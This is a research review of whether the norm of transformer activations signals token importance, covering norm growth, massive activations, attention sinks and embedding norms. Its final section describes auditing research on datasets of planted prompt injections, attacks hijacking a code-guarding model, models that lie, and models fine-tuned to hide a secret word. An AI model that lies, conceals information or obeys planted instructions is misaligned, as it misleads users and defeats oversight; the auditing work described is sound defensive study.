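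Gahtan and colleagues explain that a low D doesn't mean the layers are wasted. Each state contains all the earlier writes, so neighbouring states are bound to be similar. Even if all writes were equal in size and unrelated to one another, D would be 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Copies of the models with random weights gave similar values. For Llama-3.1-8B, D/L was 0.046 after training and 0.035 with random weights. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below 2L/(L + 1), mostly because their writes resemble one another. When Gahtan and colleagues scaled every token to the same length before averaging, all sixteen fell below it, so differences in token norm don't explain the result. A low D also doesn't mean that a model is weak. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the models with lower D/L scored higher on MMLU, although they were also larger.

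### A network that stores length separately

If norm growth weakens the late layers, preventing it should help. *LayerRoPE* sorts the existing remedies into two groups. Some scale down what enters or leaves the residual stream, for example by multiplying the normalised input of layer l by 1/√(l + 1). Others replace the single stream, for example with several parallel streams. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, go further and remove the norm from the blocks' arithmetic entirely. Their network, NAG, is the closest to a direct test of whether the computation needs the norm.

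NAG splits the state into h = ρs, where s is a vector of fixed length √n that holds the direction and ρ is a single number that holds the scale. Each block reads only s. The network then subtracts the mean from the block's output, removes any part that lies along s, and rescales what is left to length √n. Call the result u. The update is

s_new = (s + αm·u) / √(1 + α²m²)

ρ_new = ρ √(1 + α²m²)

Here α is a learned number for each layer, and m is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network computes from s. Since u is perpendicular to s and has the same length, the state turns by exactly θ = arctan(αm), regardless of ρ. Figliolia and Millidge first tried a simpler rule that multiplied the whole block output by ρ, but training was very unstable because the parts of the writes parallel to the state compounded from layer to layer.

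Because √(1 + α²m²) equals 1/cos θ, ρ grows by a factor of 1/cos θ at every layer. The norm in NAG therefore tracks how far the state has turned so far. In an ordinary model, writes can also point along the state or against it, so the norm doesn't reliably show how far the state has turned, though that is roughly what people hope to read from it.

The network uses ρ only once, after the last block, to multiply the scores for all possible next tokens. A larger ρ makes the prediction more confident but can't change which token scores highest.

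Figliolia and Millidge trained NAG and a standard baseline at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers, using 900 million parameters and 50 billion tokens of text for each model. NAG reached a lower training loss at every depth, and its advantage grew with depth. It raised HellaSwag accuracy from 50.8% to 51.7% at 18 layers and from 51.5% to 53.4% at 40. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. At 18 layers the baseline's residual norm was about 120 times as large as NAG's, but the larger norm evidently gave no benefit.

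A language model can work without norm growth, and without any block's write depending on the length of the state, at least at this small scale. Removing norm growth may not have caused the improvement, because NAG also adds a gate, centres the writes and forces them to be perpendicular, and any of these might help by itself. The gate also makes it possible to skip blocks that would turn the state by only a small fraction of their maximum angle, because αm is computed before a block runs. This rule depends on an angle and doesn't use the norm. With about 20% to 25% of the computation skipped and the saved computation used to train on more text, the models matched a full-depth baseline.

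Length still matters in ordinary models. In the baselines, Figliolia and Millidge sorted the states at each layer into 32,000 groups by direction and compared lengths within each group. On average, the 10th percentile was between 0.72 and 0.81 times the group's mean length, and the 90th was between 1.21 and 1.30 times. States with nearly the same direction get nearly the same write, which turns the shorter ones further. In the 18-layer model, which had the widest spread, a perpendicular write a tenth of the group's mean length would turn a state at the 10th percentile by 7.9 degrees and one at the 90th by 4.4.

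The same figures give some support to Heimersheim and Turner's point about erasing. If a block wrote exactly the right −v for a state of average length, it would leave about 17% to 23% of the old content in a state at the 90th percentile of length and overshoot by 24% to 38% in one at the 10th. A block that learns the typical length can erase approximately, but it has no way to correct for the particular token.

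## Very large activations on the first token

The first token does not show the steady norm growth that Heimersheim and Turner measured. In many models, its norm jumps by a factor of hundreds in one early layer and stays almost flat through the middle layers. Near the end, most of the gap between its norm and those of other tokens closes. If a large norm meant that a token was important, the first token would be the most important one in nearly every text, whatever word it was.

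Almost all of this length comes from a few coordinates. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) call the values in these coordinates massive activations. They define a value as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same layer.

### Size, location and stability

Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in the same few coordinates of a given model on every input, but the tokens that carry them differ between models:

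| Model | Two largest magnitudes | Median magnitude | Coordinates | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 and 1,547 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 and 781 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 and 5,296 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation; words such as "and" and "of" |

Massive activations are also very rare. For a short sentence, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in one layer of LLaMA2-7B are massive. They differ from the "outlier features" described in earlier work on compressing models, which are coordinates with fairly large values on many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier features in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none coincided with the coordinates of massive activations.

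These very large values barely change from one text to another. Across 100 sequences, the largest value in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, or 5.5% of the average. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation was about 1% of the average. A median-sized value in LLaMA2-7B varied far more relative to its size, averaging 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.3.

Almost any token develops massive activations when it comes first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, put every token in the vocabulary at the first position. In LLaMA 2 7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens developed massive activations there, and the share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters from scripts with little training text. Tokens that developed massive activations at the first position rarely did so at later ones.

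The resulting vectors also point in almost the same direction. Wang, Zhang and Salzmann (2025), in *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models*, collected every LLaMA2-7B state with a norm above 500, from all layers and positions of 1,000 text samples. The average angle between any two of these states was only 3.1 degrees, and in seven other models the average ranged from 1.0 to 8.0 degrees. This stability does not require a fixed start marker at the beginning of every input. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, also found it in Qwen3-4B, which has no such marker and so begins each input with a different word.

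Very large activations do not always appear on the first token. According to *House of Cards* (2024), Mistral-7B's massive activations appear on the start marker if the input has one, and on the first full stop otherwise. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, found no massive activations in one version of OLMo-2-7B. Wang and colleagues found no high-norm tokens in BERT and similar models, in which tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones.

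### How they form and disappear

In a standard language model, a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token can attend only to itself. The attention block therefore applies the same linear map to the first token in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that this map turns the token's state towards a particular trigger direction. Wang and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B, even a random embedding that the model never learned has a raised norm at this position. Full stops and newlines can have high norms without attention. When Wang and colleagues removed all the attention blocks and ran each token by itself, these two were still among the five with the highest norms.

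The jump itself happens in a feed-forward block. In LLaMA2-7B, the average norm of first tokens is 3.49 just before the feed-forward block of layer 2 and 932.25 just after it. (The third- and fourth-largest values in this model, 802 and 477, would give a vector of length 933, so the first token may carry those two and the full stop the larger pair.) In most recent models, the block computes

FFN(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

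where x is the normalised input, ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate, and SiLU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. Each neuron in the block thus multiplies two readings of the same input, and its output can grow with the square of that input. Sun, Canziani and colleagues show that in LLaMA 2 7B the output in a massive coordinate k is roughly

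FFN(x)_k ≈ λ_k (s·x)²

where s is the trigger direction and λ_k is a constant that is very large for these coordinates. They share nearly the same s, which is why they grow together and keep almost fixed ratios to one another. The square explains why so few tokens are affected. With 4,096 dimensions, a random input has a typical cosine of 1/64 with s. An input with a cosine of 0.5 gets (0.5 × 64)² = 1,024 times as much output.

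This derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, checked this in six models and found it approximately true only in LLaMA-2-7B. They trace the jump to a single coordinate of the block's input, which they call the gating channel. In LLaMA-3.2-1B this is coordinate 894, which in one example had a value of 8.8 on the first token, while every other coordinate was below 2 in magnitude. If the gating channel has a large value c, and a neuron's two readings give it weights g and u, the neuron produces about g·u·c² when g·c is positive and almost nothing when it is negative. The output is again quadratic, but this derivation doesn't need the disputed assumption. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one neuron dominates the sum, and its output weights already have the shape of a massive activation.

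Mao and colleagues also fed the block random vectors. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest value into coordinate 894, but not when they moved it into coordinate 0 or 1742. Their disagreement with Sun, Canziani and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because a single coordinate is also a direction.

After the jump, the values persist because later blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to these coordinates. In LLaMA2-7B, the massive activations stay nearly constant until layer 30, and then layer 31 adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. Heimersheim and Turner argue that old content is hard to erase, but massive activations are probably an exception because their size is so predictable. In LLaMA2-13B, adding a constant of the opposite sign would typically leave a remainder of only about 1%. Other models don't cancel them so completely.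 Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that models tend to even out the norms in the last layers more by lengthening the other tokens' vectors than by shrinking the first token's.

### The link to attention sinks

An attention head scores each token it can see by comparing that token's key vector with the current token's query vector. It converts the scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to compute a weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors. An attention sink is a token that receives much of this weight regardless of its content. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations appear on two tokens in the output of layer 2. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that these two tokens receive most of the attention from layer 3 on.

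RMSNorm connects the two phenomena. For example, one first-token state in LLaMA2-13B has massive values of 1,264 and 781 among its 5,120 dimensions. Its length is about 1,486, so RMSNorm divides each coordinate by about 21. Before the learned gains are applied, the massive values become 61 and 38, while an ordinary value of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The block therefore receives a nearly constant vector with almost no information about which word the token is. Each key is a linear projection of that vector, so it is nearly constant too. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in sink heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to one another's keys.

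Normalisation also limits how much the size of a massive activation matters. If the massive part has a length of 1,500 and the other coordinates together have a length of 50, the whole vector is within 1.9 degrees of the massive part's constant direction. Making the massive part ten times as long reduces the angle to 0.2 degrees, which makes little difference to the next block.

Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights must sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The head can then put the weight on a token with a constant key, which does little harm, partly because value vectors at sinks are often small. Sun, Chen and colleagues split the attention output in LLaMA2-7B into the part from tokens with massive activations and the part from all other tokens. The first part was nearly identical at every position and very similar across inputs. They conclude that the model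 uses these tokens to add a constant bias to the attention output.

### Zeroing the values or fixing them at their average

In their 2024 experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear, and let the rest of the computation run. They set the activations to zero in one test and to their average over 100 other text sequences in another. They measured accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks, and perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on three text collections. A model that gave all 32,000 tokens in LLaMA2's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000.

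| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B, WikiText perplexity | LLaMA2-7B, accuracy | LLaMA2-13B, WikiText perplexity | LLaMA2-13B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zero ablation makes these few values look like some of the most important in the model, while mean ablation makes them look irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether the model fails without a value, and mean ablation tests whether later computation uses the value's variation across inputs. These two models depend on their massive activations, but the activations carry almost no information about the input, much like the constant b in y = Wx + b.

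In LLaMA2-7B, mean ablation removes all the variation in the largest value and does no measurable harm. It typically changes that value by about 141, which is much less than the change of about 2,557 from zero ablation but still about 700 times the size of a median value.

The damage from zeroing is harder to interpret. As a control, Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the same number of median-sized values and saw no loss. But this changes each value by a fraction of one unit instead of by hundreds or thousands, so the control can't separate the role of the massive coordinates from the size of the change. Besides removing a constant, zeroing the massive coordinates makes the vector far shorter, so RMSNorm divides by a much smaller number and the ordinary coordinates return to full size. Later blocks then receive a first token that looks like an ordinary word, which would have been rare in training.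 Some of the damage is therefore probably what Li and Janson call spoofing.

Owen and colleagues repeated the experiment on many more models, this time with a start marker at the beginning of each input. These are some of their WikiText perplexities:

| Model | Unchanged | Zero | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 2.62 × 10⁷ | 4.99 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
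| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

Replacing massive activations with their average does little harm in any model in this table, but setting them to zero does serious harm only in some. In the other models, massive activations are neither informative nor, by this test, necessary. The size of the activations doesn't predict which models these are. Owen and colleagues had to run the Gemma-3 models at higher numerical precision because their activations exceeded 65,536, the limit of the usual 16-bit format. Yet zeroing the massive activations in Gemma-3-12B barely raised perplexity, while zeroing much smaller ones in LLaMA2-7B made the model useless.

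Owen and colleagues found no clear marker of the difference. Zeroing the values showed a weak tendency to do more damage when they rise abruptly, stay flat and then fall abruptly, though Gemma-7B doesn't fit this pattern. In models where the values grow in several steps, such as Falcon-2-11B, later blocks may rebuild what the intervention removed, which would make the values look less necessary than they are.

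### Preventing massive activations in trained models

Another way to test the role of these activations is to stop them from forming. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first layer's feed-forward output at the first token. They left that token's attention output and all other tokens alone. The first token's norm then stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, instead of exceeding them by a factor of 100 or more. The sink rate, which is the share of heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention on average, fell from between 0.85 and 1.0 to zero. The entropy of the representation stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02 bits.

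To calculate this entropy, they stack all the token vectors of one layer as the rows of a matrix. A singular value decomposition divides the total squared length of the rows among perpendicular directions, with shares p₁, p₂ and so on that sum to one. The entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

and it is low when one direction holds nearly everything. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that a single long vector is enough to cause this. The largest share has to be at least as large as the first token's own share of the total:

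p₁ ≥ |x₀|² / Σ |xᵢ|²

For example, if 999 tokens have activations of length 10 and the first token's activation has length 1,000, then p₁ is at least about 0.91. If the first token's activation has length 3,000, p₁ is at least about 0.99.

They interpret the low entropy as a phase in which the model compresses its representations. But the entropy would fall just as far if the other 999 vectors didn't change. To find out whether those vectors become more alike, one would have to recalculate the entropy without the first token.

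The effect on sinks is more informative because arithmetic doesn't guarantee it. In a trained LLaMA3 8B, the sinks depend on this one write. But the ablation removes the write's direction along with its length, so it doesn't show that length matters. Norm, sink rate and entropy also describe the model's internal state, not its predictions. Wang and colleagues examined the output of LLaMA2-7B after a similar intervention. When they removed the trigger component from the input to the feed-forward block of layer 2, the high norms disappeared and the model produced random text.

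Mao and colleagues made a smaller change, overwriting only the gating channel of the first token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, just before the second layer's feed-forward block. They then measured the next layer's sink score, the average fraction of attention that the first token receives. Over ten sentences, the score was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.81. The score stayed there for all channel values down to −2.5 and fell to about 0.46 at −7.5 and below, where the massive activations also disappeared.

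Two details of this curve bear on what the gating channel does:

- The score was still about 0.89 when the channel was set to 25. If the block's output grows with the square of the channel, the massive activations should then be about eight times as large as normal. Beyond some threshold, their size evidently makes no difference to the sink, as the normalisation argument predicts.
- The score was also about 0.89 when the channel was set to zero. In one of their examples, the four ordinary tokens had values between −0.76 and 1.03 in this channel, and none of them had massive activations. An ordinary value is therefore not enough to break the sink. The first token's other coordinates presumably contribute as well, which fits a trigger direction better than a single controlling channel.

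The remaining 0.46 is partly due to how the score works. The first token always gives itself all its attention, the second can split its attention between two tokens, and so on. With perfectly even attention, the score would be 0.29 for a ten-token sentence and 0.18 for a twenty-token one.

### Functional bias or by-product of training

These results have two main interpretations. Sun, Chen and colleagues see massive activations as a functional bias. In their view, the model's computation requires a constant, which is stored on tokens where it does little harm. The first token is visible from every position, and a full stop carries little meaning. Sun, Canziani and colleagues see massive activations as a by-product of the usual architecture and training recipe, which a model may use but could work without.

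To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design or training at a time. Their sink ratio measures how widespread attention sinks are.

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
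| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each coordinate instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Input-dependent gate on each attention head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
| Training loss from positions 1,024 to 4,096 only | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Attention heads with 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

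The size of the largest activation is a poor indicator of how good the model is. Among all runs with a perplexity of 10.0 or 10.1, the largest activation ranges from 92 to 42,365. Doubling the training text improved perplexity and halved the largest activation, while removing weight decay made perplexity slightly worse and tripled the largest activation.

The number of sinks and the size of the largest activations can also change in opposite directions. The model with a bounded function in place of RMSNorm has more sinks than the baseline and almost no massive activations. The model trained only on later positions has activations ten times as large as the baseline's and far fewer sinks. But the two aren't fully independent. As the dimension of the attention heads rose from 8 to 128, the sink ratio and the largest activation both rose, and perplexity improved. Sun, Canziani and colleagues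 report a single figure for each setting, so small differences in the table may be noise.

These retraining runs are strong evidence that a language model can be good without massive activations. They don't contradict the collapse of LLaMA2-7B after zeroing, because zeroing tests what a finished model depends on and doesn't show what the model could have learned instead.

The view that massive activations serve a function holds in a narrower form, because the mechanisms that replace them tend to do a similar job. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had an extra learned key and value, independent of the text. It performed as well as the standard version and had no massive activations, but Owen and colleagues found this remedy ineffective in some cases. In the 2026 runs, a gate that depends on the current state removed both the attention sinks and the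 massive activations. A fixed gate on each head left a sink ratio of 41.3% and a largest activation of 1,884.

The difference between the two gates suggests that models need a way to adjust each head's contribution for each input, not just a constant. The first token's vector can serve this purpose even if it is the same every time, because the information is in how much each head attends to it. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that sink strength in the middle and late layers of Pythia 410M varies with the prompt. The first token's norm would not show that variation, since it is nearly the same for every prompt.

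## Norms of different kinds of token

Norm can also depend on the kind of token, so leaving out the first token does not make the remaining norms comparable. Suppose names have longer vectors than articles and also matter more to the answer. Norm will then correlate with importance across a text, even if among the names themselves norm is unrelated to importance.

The size of this problem depends on which vector one measures. In word-embedding models, which give each word a single fixed vector, rare and frequent words differ greatly in norm. A transformer's input embedding is also one fixed vector per token, though training shapes it differently. In the middle layers of the transformers that researchers have compared, rare and frequent words have almost the same average norm, though some punctuation marks still have unusual norms.

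### Fixed word vectors and information gain

The idea that a long vector belongs to an informative word is older than today's language models. Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, gave it a precise form for skip-gram with negative sampling. This method learns one vector per word by training it to tell the word's real neighbours from random words. They measured a word's information gain with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

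KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [ p(w′|w) / p(w′) ]

Here p(w′) is the frequency of the word w′ in the whole text, p(w′|w) is its frequency within a few words of w, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The result is zero if w gives no information about its neighbours. It was 0.04 for "the", "in" and "and", and 10.24 for "stenella", a genus of dolphins.

Oyama and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors on 17 million words of text. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, the squared norm was nearly a linear function of KL(w), with R² = 0.831. Their derivation shows where this comes from. In a perfectly trained model, p(w′|w) is proportional to a baseline frequency times exp(u·v′), where u is the vector for w and v′ is a second vector for the neighbour w′. Let u₀ be the vector that predicts the overall word frequencies. As u moves away from u₀, the predicted neighbours become more specific,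 and for small distances

2 KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀ G (u − u₀)

where G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors. The right-hand side is a squared distance from u₀ that weights some directions more than others. The plain squared norm approximates it, up to a constant factor, if u₀ is close to zero and G weights directions about equally.

Word frequency distorts both the squared norm and the KL divergence. When Oyama and colleagues shuffled the text at random, which destroys every real association between words, rare words still had a large KL divergence. A word that occurs ten times has too few neighbours to match the overall frequencies, even if those neighbours are a random sample. To correct the squared norm, the researchers subtracted its third percentile among words of similar frequency.

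They tested the correction by using the norm to tell proper nouns from verbs, and scored it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example, here a proper noun, has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = Pr(s₊ > s₋) + ½ Pr(s₊ = s₋)

An AUROC of 1 means that every positive example scores above every negative one, and 0.5 is chance. Below 0.5, positive examples tend to score lower, so 0.3 is as informative as 0.7 if the order is reversed. The raw squared norm separated proper nouns from verbs with an AUROC of 0.656, and the corrected norm reached 0.842. For proper nouns against adjectives, the correction raised the AUROC from 0.626 to 0.728. So even where the theory fits best, the norm is much more informative among words of similar frequency than across the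 whole vocabulary.

Amigó, Ghajari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Correspondence between the Squared Norm and Information Content*, relate the squared norm to −log P(w), which measures only how rare a word is. They prove that the two are proportional if information rises smoothly with the norm and each coordinate contributes to it independently. In their tests, the relation held closely for single words in static and transformer models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, but only when the vectors of a word's pieces were combined in certain ways.

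For longer texts, the researchers expected information to grow roughly in proportion to the number of words. People often use the last token to represent a whole text, but in LLaMA the squared norm of that token eventually levelled off. The same happened with the marker that BERT, an older transformer trained to fill in missing words, adds at the start of its input. In these two models, the norm of a single summary token is therefore not a reliable measure of how much text the model has processed.

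Oyama and colleagues also extended their theory to the final state u of transformers, which is the vector that the output matrix multiplies. They used KL divergence to compare the model's predicted word distribution with an average one. In RoBERTa (a variant of BERT) and Llama 2, the squared distance between u and a reference state u₀ rose approximately linearly with this divergence, though the relationship was less clear than in skip-gram.

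This only weakly supports treating norm as a measure of importance. The divergence describes how specific the prediction at a position is, not how much the token there affects the answer. Also, in Llama 2, u has already passed through the final RMSNorm, so its distance from u₀ depends only on the angle between them, apart from the effect of the learned gains.

### Rare and frequent words in the middle layers

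Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, collected about 12 million states from 739,106 sentences in BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, using two sizes of each. They grouped the states by token and applied a standard identity. If x is the state of a given token in one context, then over all its contexts

mean of |x|² = |mean of x|² + variance of x

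In the sixth layer of the smaller BERT, the values for "once", a common word with little content, and "winked" were:

| Token | Mean squared norm | Squared norm of the mean state | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| once | 494.1 | 239.9 | 254.2 |
| winked | 485.6 | 404.5 | 81.1 |

The square roots of the first column are 22.2 for "once" and 22.0 for "winked", so typical states of the two words have about the same norm. The norm of the mean state is 15.5 for "once" and 20.1 for "winked". "Once" occurs in more varied contexts, so its states point in more varied directions and cancel more when averaged. Across the vocabulary, the mean squared norm in BERT's middle layer hardly changed with word frequency, but the squared norm of the mean state fell as words became more common.

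This may explain why rarity is so visible in fixed word vectors, since a single vector that serves every context is more like the mean state than like any one occurrence. Anyone making a claim about "the norm of a word" therefore needs to specify whether it is the average of the norms or the norm of the average vector.

Yamagiwa and Shimodaira suggest that LayerNorm keeps the mean squared norm so even in BERT and RoBERTa. These models normalise after adding each block's output, so the state itself is the output of a LayerNorm step. Its length can vary only through the learned gains and offsets, and depends entirely on the vector's direction before they are applied. GPT-2 normalises only the inputs to its blocks, yet the norm was similarly even in its middle layers, so this can't be the whole explanation.

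### Punctuation and special markers

Punctuation can have much higher norms than ordinary words, at least in models that develop massive activations on later tokens. Wang and colleagues found that after layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B, ordinary tokens beyond the first position have an average norm of 46.88, compared with 932 for first tokens. The ordinary full stop and the newline can reach high norms without attention, as can the Chinese full stop and the start marker. In the Pythia models, the first token and the full stop already had much higher norms than other tokens after 5,000 of 143,000 training steps.

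In LLaMA2-7B, only the first full stop in a text has massive activations, so two full stops in the same paragraph can have very different norms, even though they are the same token and probably have similar functions in their sentences.

BERT has no such extremes, but the norms of its special tokens and punctuation still vary. *Towards Explainability of SLMs by investigating Token Level Activation* (Ghosh, Datta and colleagues, 2026) gives example sentences in which most tokens at layer 8 have norms between 19 and 22. The end-of-input marker has a norm between 9 and 11. A question mark has a norm of 10.9 in one sentence and 21.0 in another of almost the same form.

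### High-activation tokens in a small model

Ghosh and colleagues propose the layer-8 norm in BERT as a measure of a token's semantic importance. They chose layer 8 because they expected it to combine grammatical structure with meaning. They ran 732 sentences through the model, most of them apparently expressing a sentiment, and calculated the norm of every token's state. A token counts as high-activation if its norm is above the 75th percentile for its sentence. They report that content words are consistently high-activation.

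Their published examples make this hard to accept. They list the layer-8 norms for "Who is the prime minister of Canada?" twice, with different values, and also give norms for "Who is the president of France?":

| Token | Canada, first listing | Canada, second listing | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 19.66 | 18.87 | 19.74 |
| who | 21.00 | 19.80 | 20.97 |
| is | 20.81 | 19.78 | 20.65 |
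| the | 20.36 | 19.93 | 20.30 |
| prime | 21.98 | 20.42 | – |
| minister / president | 21.41 | 20.36 | 21.08 |
| of | 21.38 | 20.89 | 20.91 |
| Canada / France | 21.40 | 21.40 | 20.99 |
| ? | 10.91 | 19.85 | 21.05 |
| End marker | 9.59 | 9.57 | 10.91 |

In the first listing, the top-quarter rule selects "prime", "minister" and "Canada", as Ghosh and colleagues would expect, but "of" misses the cut-off by only about 0.02. In the second listing, the rule selects "of" and drops "minister". In the sentence about France, it selects "president" and the question mark but not "France". These results count every token and use the standard interpolation for percentiles. The range from "the" to "prime" in the first listing is about 8%, while the value for "prime" differs by about 7% between two listings of the same sentence at the same layer.

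A threshold at the 75th percentile also labels about a quarter of the tokens in any sentence as high-activation, however similar their norms are and even if the differences are noise.

Ghosh and colleagues also measured how far each state moves when the wording changes. When "Enjoying a beautiful day at the park!" became "Enjoying a beautiful walk at the beach!", the states at the two replaced nouns moved by 17.8 and 15.8, together about 46% of the movement summed over all tokens. The states at the unchanged words "at" and "the" moved by 8.9 and 8.0, more than the 7.1 at "beautiful". The paper also gives a higher figure, 76% of the movement for high-activation tokens, but it comes from a hypothetical example that begins with "Suppose".

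Swapping a word in the input and comparing the resulting states shows only that BERT represents different words differently. Ghosh and colleagues did not ablate or patch any state, or measure the effect of a high-norm token on the model's output. No causal evidence therefore supports their reading of the norm as semantic importance, and the descriptive evidence for it is also weak.

### Thirteen signals for choosing tokens to explain

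A much larger study, *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026), tested whether researchers can at least use the norm to find the right tokens. It used two trained models. A verbalizer turns an activation into a short paragraph, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from that paragraph. Each explanation takes about 130 generated tokens, so explaining every position in a long transcript requires a lot of compute. Torrielli and colleagues looked for a score that would take little compute and pick out the positions with useful explanations.

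They used Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-3-12B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B, reading each at one layer about two thirds of the way through. Their four datasets each involve a threat that an auditor might look for:

- OpenPromptInjection contains texts in which an attacker has planted an instruction.
- Tensor Trust contains attacks that people wrote to hijack a model that is guarding an access code.
- Liars' Bench contains honest and lying answers from the model under audit. It covers only Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B.
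- The "taboo" models are copies of the four models, fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

This gives 14 combinations of model and dataset. The verbalizer generated an explanation for every token in every transcript, including the chat template, 4,705,657 in total. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then classified each explanation separately as being about the threat or not.

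On OpenPromptInjection, these relevance labels are closely associated with the threat. Within the user message, an explanation was 13 to 66 times as likely to count as relevant inside the planted instruction as outside it. The labels are less informative on Tensor Trust, where 68% to 86% of all explanations counted as relevant, partly because a model that is only obeying its instruction to guard the code also meets the judge's criterion for relevance.

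Torrielli and colleagues compared 13 signals available from one ordinary run of the model. Four describe the next-token prediction (its entropy, for example), four describe the attention pattern, and five describe the activation. One of these five is the relative norm, |h| divided by the median norm in the same portion of the data. As a baseline, they trained a logistic regression that uses only a token's position, its chat role (system message, user message, reply or template) and its segment of the transcript, so it doesn't require running the model.

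The table gives the AUROC of the relative norm, followed by that of the chat-structure baseline:

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 0.359 / 0.786 | 0.603 / 0.759 | 0.618 / 0.774 | 0.345 / 0.819 |
| Tensor Trust | 0.517 / 0.649 | 0.719 / 0.709 | 0.671 / 0.658 | 0.642 / 0.738 |
| Liars' Bench | – | – | 0.556 / 0.915 | 0.382 / 0.943 |
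| Taboo models | 0.381 / 0.850 | 0.483 / 0.850 | 0.416 / 0.831 | 0.690 / 0.904 |

The relative norm ranges from 0.345 to 0.719. A larger norm goes with relevance in eight combinations and a smaller norm in the other six. The direction can differ between models on the same dataset. In OpenPromptInjection, relevant tokens tend to have larger norms in the Gemma models and smaller ones in Qwen and Llama. Always treating a larger norm as a sign of relevance gives an average AUROC of 0.527, barely above chance. Choosing the better direction for each combination raises the average to 0.618, but that requires labelled data.

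All four models agree on the direction only in Tensor Trust, the dataset with the least informative labels.

The strongest single signal was a property of the activation in 11 of the 14 combinations, but it was the relative norm only once, for Gemma-3-12B on Tensor Trust. More often it was the distance between neighbouring tokens' states outside the massive coordinates, or the share of the squared norm in those coordinates. No signal exceeded 0.796 in any combination.

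The chat-structure baseline beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 cases, all except the Gemma models on Tensor Trust. The comparison favours the baseline somewhat, because it learns a weight for each feature from the labels, while each signal learns only a direction. Torrielli and colleagues think this gives the baseline no advantage, which seems optimistic. Still, the baseline was useful in practice. When it was used to choose which 5% of positions to explain, the audit kept 99.5% of its success rate on OpenPromptInjection and 95.8% on the taboo models, compared with 76.1% and 59.4% for random choice.

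However, chat structure does not fully explain the norm's predictive value. When Torrielli and colleagues compared only tokens in the same segment, chat role and range of positions, the norm's direction-adjusted average fell only from 0.618 to 0.612. The weak association that remains could come from the type of token, the transcript or the content of the state.

### Why the top-ranked token was often useless

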